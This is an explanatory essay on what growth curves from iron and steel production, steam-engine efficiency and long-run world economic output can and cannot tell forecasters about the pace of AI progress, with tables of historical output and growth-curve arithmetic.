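# What growth curves from iron production and other technologies can tell forecasters of AI

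## The argument from similar growth curves

A growth curve is a graph of some quantity against time. Economists, engineers and historians have drawn them for tonnes of iron, the speed of aircraft, the price of solar panels and the output of the world economy, and many of these curves look similar. The line stays close to zero for a very long time, rises slowly, and then climbs so steeply that the earlier values look negligible. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare one of these curves with AI's and argue from the similarity.

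People have smelted iron since antiquity, but a graph of cumulative production stays near zero for many centuries and then shoots up in the industrial era. AI research began in the 1950s, produced little that the wider public noticed for decades, and has recently moved very fast. According to the argument, because the two histories look alike, what happened with iron is a guide to what will happen with AI.

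"Iron production" can mean annual production, the amount made in one year, or cumulative production, the total made up to a given date. Only annual production can fall. *Peak Steel*, a blog post by The Honest Sorcerer, reports that annual world steel output stopped growing in 2021. Cumulative output kept rising because every new tonne adds to the total.

The argument is older than AI. The historian Henry Adams applied it to coal in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904). The world's coal output, measured as usable power, had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Adams checked this rate against ocean steamers by starting from 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving it for each decade back, which gave 234 horsepower in 1835, a result he accepted. He had opened the chapter by warning that "images are not arguments", but he then applied the ten-year doubling to forces he could not measure,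 and from there to the human mind. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, report that by 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Three conclusions from one picture

Some people conclude from the long, slow start of these curves that AI will pass through a long weak stage that gives warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a dispute about this between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano forecast that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He argued that anyone who can build an impressive machine today could probably have built a slightly worse one a little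 earlier, and that past technologies mostly improved along smooth curves. If he is right, people will have time to test AI systems just short of human ability, and to win governments' support, before the dangerous ones arrive.

Others look at the same slow start and conclude that a flat past is no reason to expect a flat future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has made this case for decades. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a passage in which he complains that people project the most recent rate of progress forward, even when they have lived long enough to see the rate change. This conclusion only removes a bad argument for stagnation. Kurzweil goes on to make a much bolder claim, that the 21st century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress. That does not follow from the first conclusion, because a flat past is no reason to expect a steep future either.

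The third group focuses on the top of the curve. Their slogan is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves, which rise slowly at first, speed up and then level off at a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models AI capability as the product of several components that each follow their own S-curve. It proves that, under these assumptions, the product grows exponentially at first and flattens once the last component has passed the midpoint of its rise. New breakthroughs would then be necessary to keep growth going. If researchers keep supplying new components, they keep delaying the plateau.

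The three views are compatible in the abstract, because a single S-curve has a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top. They conflict when someone applies the curve to AI at a particular date. A slow start gives useful warning only if AI will remain visibly weak and fairly harmless for years. Kurzweil's bold conclusion holds only if the steep part lies ahead. Levelling off is reassuring only if the top is close and low. AI cannot be at all of these points on the curve at once, and the three groups would give a government very different advice.

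The first two conclusions also conflict on what an observer would notice as AI improves. Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's side with an AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper about improvement on a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate stays the same throughout, and going from 5 to 200 takes a little over three years. The AI in this example does pass through a weak stage, but hardly anyone would see it as a warning.

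Adams reached opposite conclusions at different times. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, he first projected the horsepower of steamers forward to a limit, where the coal would run short. After seeing electric dynamos at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, he began to anticipate "infinite costless energy within a generation". Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagreed in the same way. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, as Fisher and Severini note, but Kurzweil saw an exponential where Modis saw the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but he thinks that successors take over in a "cascade of S-curves", and that he and Modis differ only about how long the levelling will take.

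### Four shapes of growth

To see why the pictures settle so little, it helps to have the shapes written out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gets three of them from one equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the amount of something, dA/dt is how fast it is growing, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly the present amount feeds further growth. With r = 0, the amount has no influence and growth is linear. With r = 1, growth is exponential, which means the percentage rate is constant. With any r above 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic, which means A would reach infinity at a finite date if the growth continued. The logistic curve, the standard S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, but its percentage growth rate falls to zero as A approaches a ceiling K. In the formulas below, A₀ is the starting amount, and the hyperbola is the case r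 = 2.

| Shape | Speed of growth, dA/dt | Amount at time t | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | k | A₀ + kt | Lengthens |
| Exponential | kA | A₀eᵏᵗ | Constant |
| Hyperbolic | kA² | A₀ / (1 − kA₀t) | Shrinks to zero |
| Logistic | kA − kA²/K | K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e⁻ᵏᵗ) | Nearly constant, then lengthens |

The table below compares four growth curves that all start at 1. The linear series adds 1 each decade, and the exponential doubles each decade. The hyperbola would reach infinity in year 100. The logistic at first grows at almost the same rate as the exponential but has a ceiling of 100.

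| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| 60 | 7 | 64 | 2.5 | 39.3 |
| 80 | 9 | 256 | 5 | 72.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 512 | 10 | 83.8 |
| 99 | 10.9 | 955 | 100 | 90.6 |

For 80 years the hyperbola is the least striking series in the table. It catches up with the linear series in year 90, and nine years later it is about nine times as large. Using such a model doesn't require believing that growth will actually reach infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone who works with these models does. The usual view is that a hyperbola may fit well for a while but must fail before its final date. Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate rises, without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which gives an exponential of an exponential.

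In year 20, the exponential is at 4 and the logistic is at 3.9. If the logistic's ceiling were 10,000 instead of 100, it would also be at 4.0. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold changes the year-20 figure by about 3 per cent, which is less than the error in most historical data. This arithmetic is the basis for a remark in the entry on technological forecasting at LessWrong, a discussion forum, that nobody can distinguish an exponential from the early part of a logistic.

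A known maximum limits how much growth a forecaster can predict, but it doesn't show how close to the maximum growth will come. No steam engine can turn more than 100 per cent of its heat into work. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, gives efficiencies of 0.5 per cent around 1750, 2 per cent in 1800, 10 per cent by 1850 and 20 per cent by 1900, so the gain per half-century went from fourfold to fivefold to twofold. An engineer in 1900 could be sure that fewer than three doublings remained, but could not have known how many of them engineers would achieve. Internet use also has a maximum, since no more than 100 per cent of people can be online. In 2005 Modis fitted a logistic curve to internet use that levelled off at about 72 per cent, but Fisher and Severini put American use today at about 92 per cent and still rising.

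*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technological trends and found that growth curves are still among the popular methods. It notes that success depends on picking a suitable curve.

### Doubling time and the logarithmic axis

An exponential's doubling time is 0.69 divided by its growth rate k, so a quantity growing at 7 per cent a year doubles about every ten years, whatever its size. In the hyperbolic column, the doubling from 1 to 2 takes 50 years, the next takes 25 and the one after that 12.5, so the infinite series of doublings takes a century in total. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) identifies hyperbolic growth by a doubling time that falls towards zero.

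A logarithmic axis spaces values by ratio, where an ordinary axis spaces them by amount, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. Linear growth curves towards the horizontal, hyperbolic growth curves upwards, and logistic growth runs straight and then flattens. Curves that look alike on an ordinary axis therefore look different on a logarithmic one, provided the data cover enough time.

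The ordinary axis also makes exponential growth seem to take off at a particular time, even though the growth rate is the same every year. On a chart of the exponential column from year 0 to year 100, with 1,024 at the top, the year-50 value of 32 is 3 per cent of the way up, and the last decade accounts for half of the height. Most people would say that the series was flat until about year 70 and then took off. If the chart stops at year 50 instead, 32 is at the top, year 0 is 3 per cent of the way up, and the take-off seems to come around year 20. If the chart runs to year 200, the year-100 value is only a tenth of one per cent of the way up.

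An exponential has no bend at any particular date. Kurzweil has written of a "knee of the curve" beyond which growth turns explosive, but amitp (2005) points out in a short blog post, *singularity is near*, that replotting the curve at another scale moves the knee, always to somewhere near the right-hand edge. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes the same effect as it appears to someone on the curve. He writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is one smooth curve.

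A logarithmic time axis can mislead as well. Some of Kurzweil's charts use logarithmic scales on both axes and count time backwards from the present, so the last ten years take up as much width as the ninety before them. Kevin Kelly objected in The Technium, his online book in progress, that any function on such a chart seems to approach a singularity "now".

All this supports the modest claim about flat pasts, because a series can look flat on an ordinary axis while growing steadily throughout. It does not support the bold claim, because the steep rise at the right-hand edge is no more evidence of a take-off than the flat stretch on the left is of stagnation. If a series is also flat on a logarithmic axis, it was not growing, and anyone who expects it to grow rapidly needs a reason from outside the chart.

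### Four degrees of likeness

When someone says that AI's curve is like iron's, the claim can mean four things.

The weakest claim of similarity is that the two curves look the same on an ordinary axis, flat and then steep. This standard is very easy to meet. Every exponential has this shape if the chart covers enough doublings, and so does every hyperbola and the lower half of every logistic. Examples include the growth of bacteria in a dish and the balance of a savings account left untouched for two centuries.

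Two curves may also share the same kind of growth, meaning the same equation with different constants. The savings account and the bacteria both grow exponentially, though one doubles in decades and the other in under an hour. Identifying the kind of growth requires measurements and usually a logarithmic axis, and it is easy to get wrong. Kurzweil called his long series of evolutionary milestones exponential, while *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* finds that they lie along a hyperbola. The table shows how far exponential and hyperbolic growth can diverge.

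Two curves are more closely alike when they share a growth rate, meaning the same kind of growth with the same doubling time. Adams had this for coal and steamers, which both doubled about every ten years. He had no data series for thought, so in his last step he could not show even that the curves looked alike. A shared growth rate can also be a coincidence. Money at 7 per cent interest doubles about as fast as Adams's coal output did, but that is no reason to forecast coal output from interest on a bank account.

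The last kind of similarity is a shared cause of growth, where the forecaster knows what makes both quantities grow and what would stop them. Two quantities can share a cause without growing at the same rate, as when one epidemic spreads twice as fast as another. A shared cause is also more useful to a forecaster than a similar rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that someone who knows how quickly a disease spreads, how often patients recover and how many people can catch it can forecast where the curve will flatten. The early case counts alone would not show this.

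The three conclusions about AI require different degrees of similarity between AI and the earlier technologies. The conclusion that a flat past does not guarantee a flat future requires almost none, since one quantity that stayed flat for centuries and then rose is enough to prove it. The conclusion about warning requires similar growth rates, because the rate determines how long the warning lasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Progress in that model is gradual, but three years is still not long to prepare. The conclusion about levelling off requires similar causes of growth, because the early data do not reveal the ceiling. As *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes, forecasters of AI know what data centres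 cost to build, but they do not know why larger models keep getting better or whether that might stop.

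## Iron production since antiquity

A chart labelled "iron" could show production of iron ore, pig iron or steel. In 2024 the world produced 2,605 million tonnes of iron ore, 1,293 million tonnes of pig iron from blast furnaces, and 1,887 million tonnes of steel, according to *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), the yearbook of worldsteel, the steel producers' trade association.

Pig iron, the metal that comes out of a blast furnace, is the best single guide to how much new iron people have made since blast furnaces took over, and most of the figures below are for pig iron. Much of the weight of ore is not iron, and a running total of steel counts some of the same metal more than once because steelmakers melt scrap as well as pig iron. The use of scrap is also why the world makes more steel than pig iron. Pig iron contains several per cent of carbon, which makes it brittle, and steelmakers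 remove most of that carbon. Before steel became cheap, forges turned pig iron into bar iron, which a smith could hammer into shape.

### Before the statistics

worldsteel's *The Steel Story* dates the earliest finds of smelted iron in India to about 1800 BC, and the start of Hittite smelting in Anatolia to about 1500 BC. Early smelters used a bloomery, a small furnace that never gets hot enough to melt iron. It leaves a spongy lump of metal and slag, which a smith hammers clean. Output was tiny. *The economics of direct and indirect iron production* describes small ironworks in poor parts of Europe, among them family works in 18th-century Sweden, that ran in the slack periods of the farming year and made a few hundred kilograms a year for nearby blacksmiths. Works like these left hardly any output figures. A total for the Roman Empire or medieval Europe is therefore a guess at how many there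 were, multiplied by a guess at how much each one made.

According to Wagner, in *Background to the Great Leap Forward in Iron and Steel*, Chinese ironworkers had invented the blast furnace by the 3rd century BC, while Europeans began using it only in the 12th century AD. A blast furnace melts the iron, so workers can run it continuously and tap the metal off as a liquid. Wagner judges that China's iron industry was the largest and most efficient in the world for the two thousand years up to about 1600.

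*Song Dynasty China*, a page for teachers from Asia for Educators, puts Chinese iron output in 1078 at around 125,000 tons, six times the output in 800. That would be average growth of about 0.6 per cent a year, or one doubling every 108 years.

The estimate of Song iron output is much less certain than it looks. It starts from a tax record showing that the state received about 3,300 tonnes of iron. If this was a tenth of what the taxed ironworks made, they made 33,000 tonnes. More than two thirds of the estimate therefore comes from assumptions about parts of the industry that this tax did not cover. Another calculation from the tax records of the period gives 75,000 tons. *The traditional Chinese iron industry and its modern fate* adds that historians are still very unsure how Chinese output changed after the tenth or eleventh century, and when Europe overtook China.

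This uncertainty barely changes the cumulative curve on an ordinary axis. Even if the higher estimate is right and China kept up that output for a thousand years, the total would be about 114 million tonnes, which the world's blast furnaces now make in less than five weeks. But an error of that size would be plain on a logarithmic axis and would greatly affect estimated growth rates. The existing figures are therefore too uncertain to show whether iron production grew exponentially or faster than exponentially before 1700.

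England has the best early records, but one bad estimate misled historians into believing that iron output there fell in the later part of the charcoal era. They attributed this supposed fall to a shortage of wood. *The Production of the Iron Industry*, a chapter of Peter King's doctoral thesis, credits M. W. Flinn with tracing the mistake to Simon Sturtevant, who in 1612 grossly overestimated the number of ironworks.

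Historians who followed Flinn counted blast furnaces and multiplied by an assumed average output. King works mostly from 18th-century lists that give the output of each forge. Ironmasters drew up several of these lists to lobby Parliament, so other historians have distrusted them, but King found that many of the figures agree with surviving accounts. He suspects the 1718 list may record each forge's best year instead of its average. He thinks output before the mid-17th century probably cannot be established definitively.

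King (2005), in *The production and consumption of bar iron in early modern England*, finds two periods of rapid growth, each occurring as new techniques spread. Between 1540 and 1620, the blast furnace and the finery forge, which remelts pig iron and refines it into bar iron, displaced the bloomery in most of the country. Between 1785 and 1810, forges adopted potting and stamping, and then puddling, in which a worker stirs molten pig iron in a coal-fired furnace until the carbon burns out.

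In a later note on his data, King concedes that English bloomeries in the early 16th century may have made 50 per cent more iron than he had estimated, or even twice as much. If bloomeries made all the iron at the start of his first growth period, doubling the estimate of their output would take almost 0.9 percentage points off the annual growth rate over the following eighty years. The burst of growth would probably still be there, but it would be weaker.

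### Coke, puddling and cheap steel

English output was still small in the first half of the 18th century. *Output of English/British Pig Iron* charts average English output by decade from the 1530s to the 1740s on a scale that ends at 30,000 tons. Its chart for Britain runs to the 1850s on a scale that ends at 3.5 million tonnes. On that chart, 30,000 tonnes is less than 1 per cent of the way up, so two centuries of English ironmaking, including King's first burst of growth, would look flat.

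If output rose about a hundredfold over those 110 years, as the two scales suggest, it grew at a little over 4 per cent a year. This estimate is rough, but it is several times the highest growth rate claimed for Song China.

The usual explanation combines supply and demand. Charcoal comes from trees, so an ironworks could burn no more each year than its woods grew back. Ironmasters escaped this limit when they learned to smelt with coke, which is coal baked to drive off its impurities. Puddling then let forges refine the iron with coal as well. Steam engines powered the air blast, so furnaces no longer needed a river to drive the bellows. From the 1830s railways bought enormous quantities of iron for rails, bridges and locomotives, and they carried ore and coal to the furnaces.

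In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a process that made steel cheap. He blew air through molten pig iron, which burned out the carbon in minutes without any stirring. Steel rails lasted far longer than iron ones, and builders soon used steel in ships and tall buildings too. In 1900 the United States made 13.2 million tonnes of pig iron and 9.2 million tonnes of steel. By 1912 it was making more steel than pig iron.

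### World output since 1910

The tables of global pig iron and steel production in Smil's *Still the Iron Age* (2016) begin in 1800, by which time European governments and trade bodies had started to record output. The U.S. Geological Survey has an unbroken annual series for world pig iron production from 1910, based on figures from the industry's international institute and foreign governments. The table here uses that series up to 2010 and worldsteel's figure for 2025. Its first two rows are the rough estimates for China and Britain.

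| Period | Iron output | Iron, growth per year | Steel, growth per year | Main influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1078 | China, perhaps sixfold | 0.6% | | Army, tools |
| 1740s–1850s | Britain, roughly a hundredfold | about 4% | | Coke, puddling, steam, railways |
| 1910–1929 | World, 67 to 99 million tonnes | 2.1% | | War, then recovery |
| 1929–1950 | World, 99 to 134 million tonnes | 1.5% | | Depression, war |
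| 1950–1974 | World, 134 to 512 million tonnes | 5.7% | 5.7% | Reconstruction, cars, building |
| 1974–2000 | World, 512 to 573 million tonnes | 0.4% | 0.7% | Slack demand in rich countries |
| 2000–2010 | World, 573 to 1,040 million tonnes | 6.1% | 5.4% | China's building boom |
| 2010–2025 | World, 1,040 to 1,271 million tonnes | 1.3% | 1.7% | The boom fades |

These growth rates do not fit a single smooth curve. Iron output doubled about every twelve years from 1950 to 1975. It then grew so slowly from 1975 to 2000 that doubling at that rate would have taken about 160 years. Over the following decade, it nearly doubled.

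Forecasts that extrapolated from past iron production could have been far too high in 1974 and far too low in 1999. Someone in 1974 who extended the growth rate of the previous 24 years would have predicted about 2,200 million tonnes of pig iron for the year 2000, but actual output was 573 million. Output was almost the same in 1999 (539 million tonnes) as in 1979 (532 million), so a forecaster in 1999 could have concluded that it had reached the top of an S-curve. By 2011 it had roughly doubled to 1,090 million. Both forecasters would have had decades of reliable data, but a better curve-fitting method would not have helped them predict the coming changes in Western construction or Chinese cities.

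China accounts for all of the growth in pig iron production since 2000. Its blast furnaces made 131 million tonnes in that year and 836 million in 2025, while output in the rest of the world fell slightly, from 442 million tonnes to 435 million. Steel output outside China still rose by nearly a quarter over the same 25 years, which was possible because electric furnaces mostly melt scrap and need little pig iron.

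Now China's demand is falling too. Chinese steel use dropped from 954 million tonnes in 2021 to 796 million in 2025, according to worldsteel, while India's rose from 106 million to 160 million. World steel production peaked at 1,963 million tonnes in 2021 and was 1,849 million in 2025. The world curve was just as flat in 1999, before production rose to the 2021 peak. Whether that peak lasts depends mostly on how much India, Africa and the rest of Asia build.

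### The arithmetic of accumulation

People who compare iron with AI, mostly informally, are usually thinking of the curve of cumulative production. Part of that curve's shape comes from adding each year's output to the total, regardless of how annual production changes.

Take steady growth first. Suppose that annual production has always grown at a rate g and now stands at P. All production to date then adds up to P/g, and production in the last T years adds up to (P/g)(1 − e⁻ᵍᵀ). The share of all output that dates from the last T years is therefore

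1 − e⁻ᵍᵀ

This share reaches one half when T is 0.69/g, which is the doubling time. With growth of 3.5 per cent a year, half of all the iron ever made would date from about the last 20 years, and 30 per cent from the last ten.

Iron production actually grew much less steadily, but the result is similar. Annual figures from 1910 to 2025, with a straight line filling the gap between 2011 and 2024, add up to about 50 billion tonnes of pig iron. Half of that total dates from 2003 or later. Including iron made before 1910 would move the 2003 date back by only a year or two. For example, if world output had grown at 4 per cent a year up to 1910, all production before then would total about 1.7 billion tonnes.

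Half of all the iron ever produced was made in the last 25 years. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because steady growth of 3 per cent a year would give nearly the same result.

If annual production stops growing, the cumulative total rises in a straight line, and if annual production falls, the total still rises, but more slowly. In the four years after steel output peaked in 2021, steelworks added 7.5 billion tonnes to the total. *Efficiency stagnation in global steel production urges joint supply- and demand-side mitigation* estimates that the world produced about 45 billion tonnes of steel products from 1900 to 2015. In the ten years after 2015, steelworks made 18.5 billion tonnes of crude steel, about two fifths as much as in the previous 116 years, even though annual output was lower at the end of the decade than in the middle.

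A cumulative total has a limit only if annual output declines permanently, and even then the limit can be far above the current total. If pig iron output shrank by 5 per cent a year from now on, furnaces would still make about 25 billion more tonnes, half as much as they have made since 1910.

The next table sets the annual figures for world pig iron beside the running total.

| Decade | Average year, million tonnes | Lowest year | Highest year | Total since 1910, billion tonnes |
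|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 65 | 51 | 79 | 0.7 |
| 1920s | 74 | 37 | 99 | 1.4 |
| 1930s | 74 | 40 | 104 | 2.1 |
| 1940s | 97 | 72 | 110 | 3.1 |
| 1950s | 179 | 134 | 224 | 4.9 |
| 1960s | 320 | 256 | 411 | 8.1 |
| 1970s | 483 | 430 | 532 | 12.9 |
| 1980s | 502 | 457 | 546 | 18.0 |
| 1990s | 523 | 503 | 540 | 23.2 |
| 2000s | 765 | 573 | 956 | 30.8 |

The Great Depression is not visible in the cumulative totals in the last column. Annual world output fell by 60 per cent between 1929 and 1932, but the 1930s added as much to the total as the 1920s had. The stagnation after the 1970s is almost as hard to see. The total rose by 80 per cent between the end of 1979 and the end of 1999, although annual output was hardly higher at the end of that period than at the beginning.

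The same pattern is clearer in a single country, the United States. Its furnaces made 13.2 million tonnes of pig iron in 1900 and 91.9 million in 1973, the peak year. By 2025 output had fallen to about 21.4 million tonnes, almost the same as in 1911. A graph of annual production shows this rise and fall, but a graph of cumulative production only rises. The total since 1900 was 3.2 billion tonnes at the end of 1973 and 5.0 billion by 2011.

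American steel output fell much less, from 137 million tonnes in 1973 to 82 million in 2025, because electric furnaces now make more than 70 per cent of it. The United States has therefore lost 77 per cent of its peak pig iron output but 40 per cent of its peak steel output. Britain's decline has gone further, with pig iron output down to 1.6 million tonnes in 2025, less than in the 1850s.

A cumulative total cannot fall, so a forecaster who models AI on iron's cumulative production curve has ruled out decline before looking at the evidence.

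### Iron in use

Iron in use is the metal in standing buildings and in working vehicles and machines. It behaves differently from both annual and cumulative production because it grows when people add new products and shrinks when they scrap old ones.

Müller, Wang and Duval (2011), in *Patterns of Iron Use in Societal Evolution*, estimated the stock of iron in use in six industrialised countries and found that it had levelled off at about 8 to 12 tonnes per person in the United States, France and Britain, but not yet in Japan or Canada. Researchers commonly describe the growth of this stock as an S-curve, which is steepest while a country industrialises.

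The stock of steel per person can be expected to level off because a country needs a great deal of steel to build its first railways, power stations and apartment blocks, but afterwards mainly needs replacements. In *Steel All Over the World*, Pauliuk, Wang and Müller extended estimates of the stock to about 200 countries and estimated that it stops growing at 13 ± 2 tonnes per person, about 10 of them in construction.

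Their figures also allow a check on the explanation. They assume that construction steel lasts 75 years on average, machinery 30, vehicles 20 and appliances 15. Dividing each part of the 13-tonne stock by its lifetime suggests that a fully built country needs about 290 kilograms of steel per person per year to replace what wears out. worldsteel reports that in 2025 the United States used 262 kilograms per person and the European Union 301. The agreement is partly luck, since the lifetimes are rough and the usage figures leave out steel inside imported cars and washing machines. But it suggests why rich countries still make and buy steel even though their output has stopped growing. When the stock stops growing, annual demand settles at the replacement level and the cumulative total keeps rising in a straight line.

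The evidence for the ceiling rests on estimates, because nobody can weigh all the iron in a country. Pauliuk and colleagues start from production and trade records, subtract losses, and estimate how much old steel has left use. Their estimate of Britain's stock falls by 19 per cent when they shorten the assumed lifetimes by a quarter, and rises by 15 per cent when they lengthen them by a quarter. Their versions with fixed lifetimes show more countries levelling off than the version that infers discarded steel from how much scrap steelmakers used. All three versions show some levelling, which makes the ceiling more credible.

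The height of the plateau is less certain. The later study estimated stocks in Britain, France and Japan at 1.5 to 2 times some earlier estimates, even though two of its three authors had also written the 2011 paper. Careful researchers can disagree by that much even about a plateau that countries have already reached.

One measure can level off while others keep growing. *Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital* notes the plateau in iron and steel per person, then uses a broader measure that counts the metal used to make machinery along the whole supply chain. By that measure, machinery stocks are still growing in most regions.

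The plateau per person is also a poor guide to the world total, since most people live in countries far below it. *Efficiency stagnation* estimates that about 25 billion tonnes of steel were in use in 2015, or between 3 and 4 tonnes per person. It also finds that about 83 per cent of this stock dates from after 1990. That is higher than the post-1990 share of all steel production, about three fifths, because much of the older steel has already been scrapped. If all of today's 8.2 billion people had 13 tonnes each, the stock would be about 107 billion tonnes, more than four times the 2015 figure.

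World steel output may have been flat for the past few years because China's building boom faded before India's and Africa's grew large enough to replace it, rather than because the world has enough steel. Steel use in 2025 was 109 kilograms per person in India and 29 in Africa.

Despite these uncertainties, iron in use is a much better basis for a forecast than the cumulative curve. Forecasters know that it grows while people lack buildings and machines and levels off once they have them, and they know roughly how far along each country is. Industrialising countries share this cause of growth because they need the same kinds of things built. *Securing China's chromium supply through circular economy* already uses the S-curve to project how much chromium China's steel industry will need. Nobody has shown that AI has a saturation level like the 13 tonnes for iron.

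### Tonnage and technique

Iron output depends partly on how good people are at making iron, but also on demand and on investment in furnaces. American pig iron output fell by 80 per cent between 1929 and 1932 because customers stopped buying during the Depression, even though producers still knew how to run blast furnaces.

Population growth accounts for more than half of the increase in world steel output since 1950, measured on a logarithmic scale. Output rose almost tenfold between 1950 and 2025, from 189 to 1,849 million tonnes. Over the same period, the population grew by a factor of 3.3, from about 2.5 billion to 8.2 billion, and output per person rose threefold, from about 75 to 225 kilograms.

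The rest came largely from investment. China and India both run modern blast furnaces and electric furnaces, but China used 562 kilograms of steel per person in 2025, five times as much as India, mostly because it has been building more.

Technical performance needs its own measure, and a good one is the fuel used to make a tonne of pig iron. According to figures from Smil's book quoted in HumanProgress' *Stuff of Progress, Pt. 2*, a typical works needed almost 200 gigajoules per tonne in 1800, less than 100 by 1850, about 50 in 1900 and less than 20 in 2000. Fuel use per tonne fell by about 1.4 per cent a year in the 19th century and roughly 1 per cent a year in the 20th.

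Fuel efficiency improved tenfold over two centuries. This was impressive and sustained progress, but British output seems to have grown about a hundredfold in little more than one century. The fuel series also lacks the tonnage curve's sudden take-off, and it has a floor, because separating iron from the oxygen in its ore takes a minimum amount of energy however good the furnace is.

In AI, tonnage corresponds to measures such as the number of chips installed or the number of questions put to chatbots each day. These can rise sharply when investors spend freely and collapse when the spending stops, whether or not the models have become more capable. Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do requires a series that measures performance. For iron, that series is the fuel used per tonne, which fell over two hundred years with no sharp acceleration in the rate of improvement.

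## World economic output over thousands of years

Gross world product is the value of everything people produce in a year. Its growth rate seems to have risen from less than 0.1 per cent a year in the first millennium AD to about 3 per cent now, whereas the growth rate of iron production showed no lasting trend. If a single cause explains that rise and is still at work, growth could again become much faster. Several people who have studied the series think this would happen through AI.

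### Where the early figures come from

Economic historians have direct estimates of world output only for the last century or two. For earlier dates, they multiply an estimate of population by a guess at income per person. Bradford DeLong extended the series back to one million BC this way. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) reports that DeLong assumed a linear relation between how fast a population grew and how much each person produced, which seems to hold where people are poor.

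David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates world output starting in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people each produced $400 a year. The economist Angus Maddison used that figure, in 1990 dollars, for bare subsistence. On these estimates, world output was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Growth at a constant rate between those dates would be 0.09 per cent a year.

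Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so assuming a fixed income per person may not introduce a large error. But it makes the early output figures little more than population figures multiplied by a constant, and the population figures are unreliable. McEvedy and Jones, whose population estimates many researchers use, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. Ben Garfinkel reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that one influential set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

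Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for his work on technology and growth, gives an argument for acceleration that does not depend on these figures. Crawford quotes it in *Why progress was so slow, for so long*. If income per person was $40,000 in the year 2000 and had always grown by 2 per cent a year, it would have multiplied about 400 million times over the previous 1,000 years. Income in the year 1000 would then have been a hundredth of a cent, which nobody could have lived on, so growth must have been slower in the past.

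The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how long income per person can have grown at its modern rate. Projected back from $40,000 at 2 per cent a year, income reaches subsistence after little more than two centuries, so it must have grown more slowly before then. Most of the dispute is about whether growth rose gradually over thousands of years or jumped once, which Romer's calculation doesn't show.

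Paul Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, based on DeLong's estimates. The growth rates in the last column follow from his doubling times.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1570 | 600 | 0.12% |
| 1765 | 200 | 0.35% |
| 1860 | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1900 | 40 | 1.7% |
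| 1940 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1960 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1975 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1995 | 20 | 3.5% |

The doubling time of world output mostly falls until 1975, as it would in hyperbolic growth. Christiano estimates that the doubling after 1995 takes more than 20 years, while in Roodman's figures output doubles between 2000 and 2019.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes history as a few long stretches of exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. He replaced the oldest population figures in DeLong's series with newer estimates based partly on genetics, which gave him 54 data points covering two million years. Hanson first fitted a sum of four exponentials to the data, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004.

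One of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning. It seemed to be needed only because a plain sum makes every changeover fairly abrupt, and the industrial one was slow. Hanson therefore combined the old mode x and the new mode y with a more flexible formula:

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is the plain sum. A large value of a means that the economy switches suddenly to whichever mode is bigger, and a value near zero means that the two modes support each other and the changeover takes a long time. Three modes were then enough, with an average error of 1.7 per cent. These are the values in his revision of May 2000:

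| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

The values of *a* make some historical sense. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land, so farming displaced hunting quickly. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

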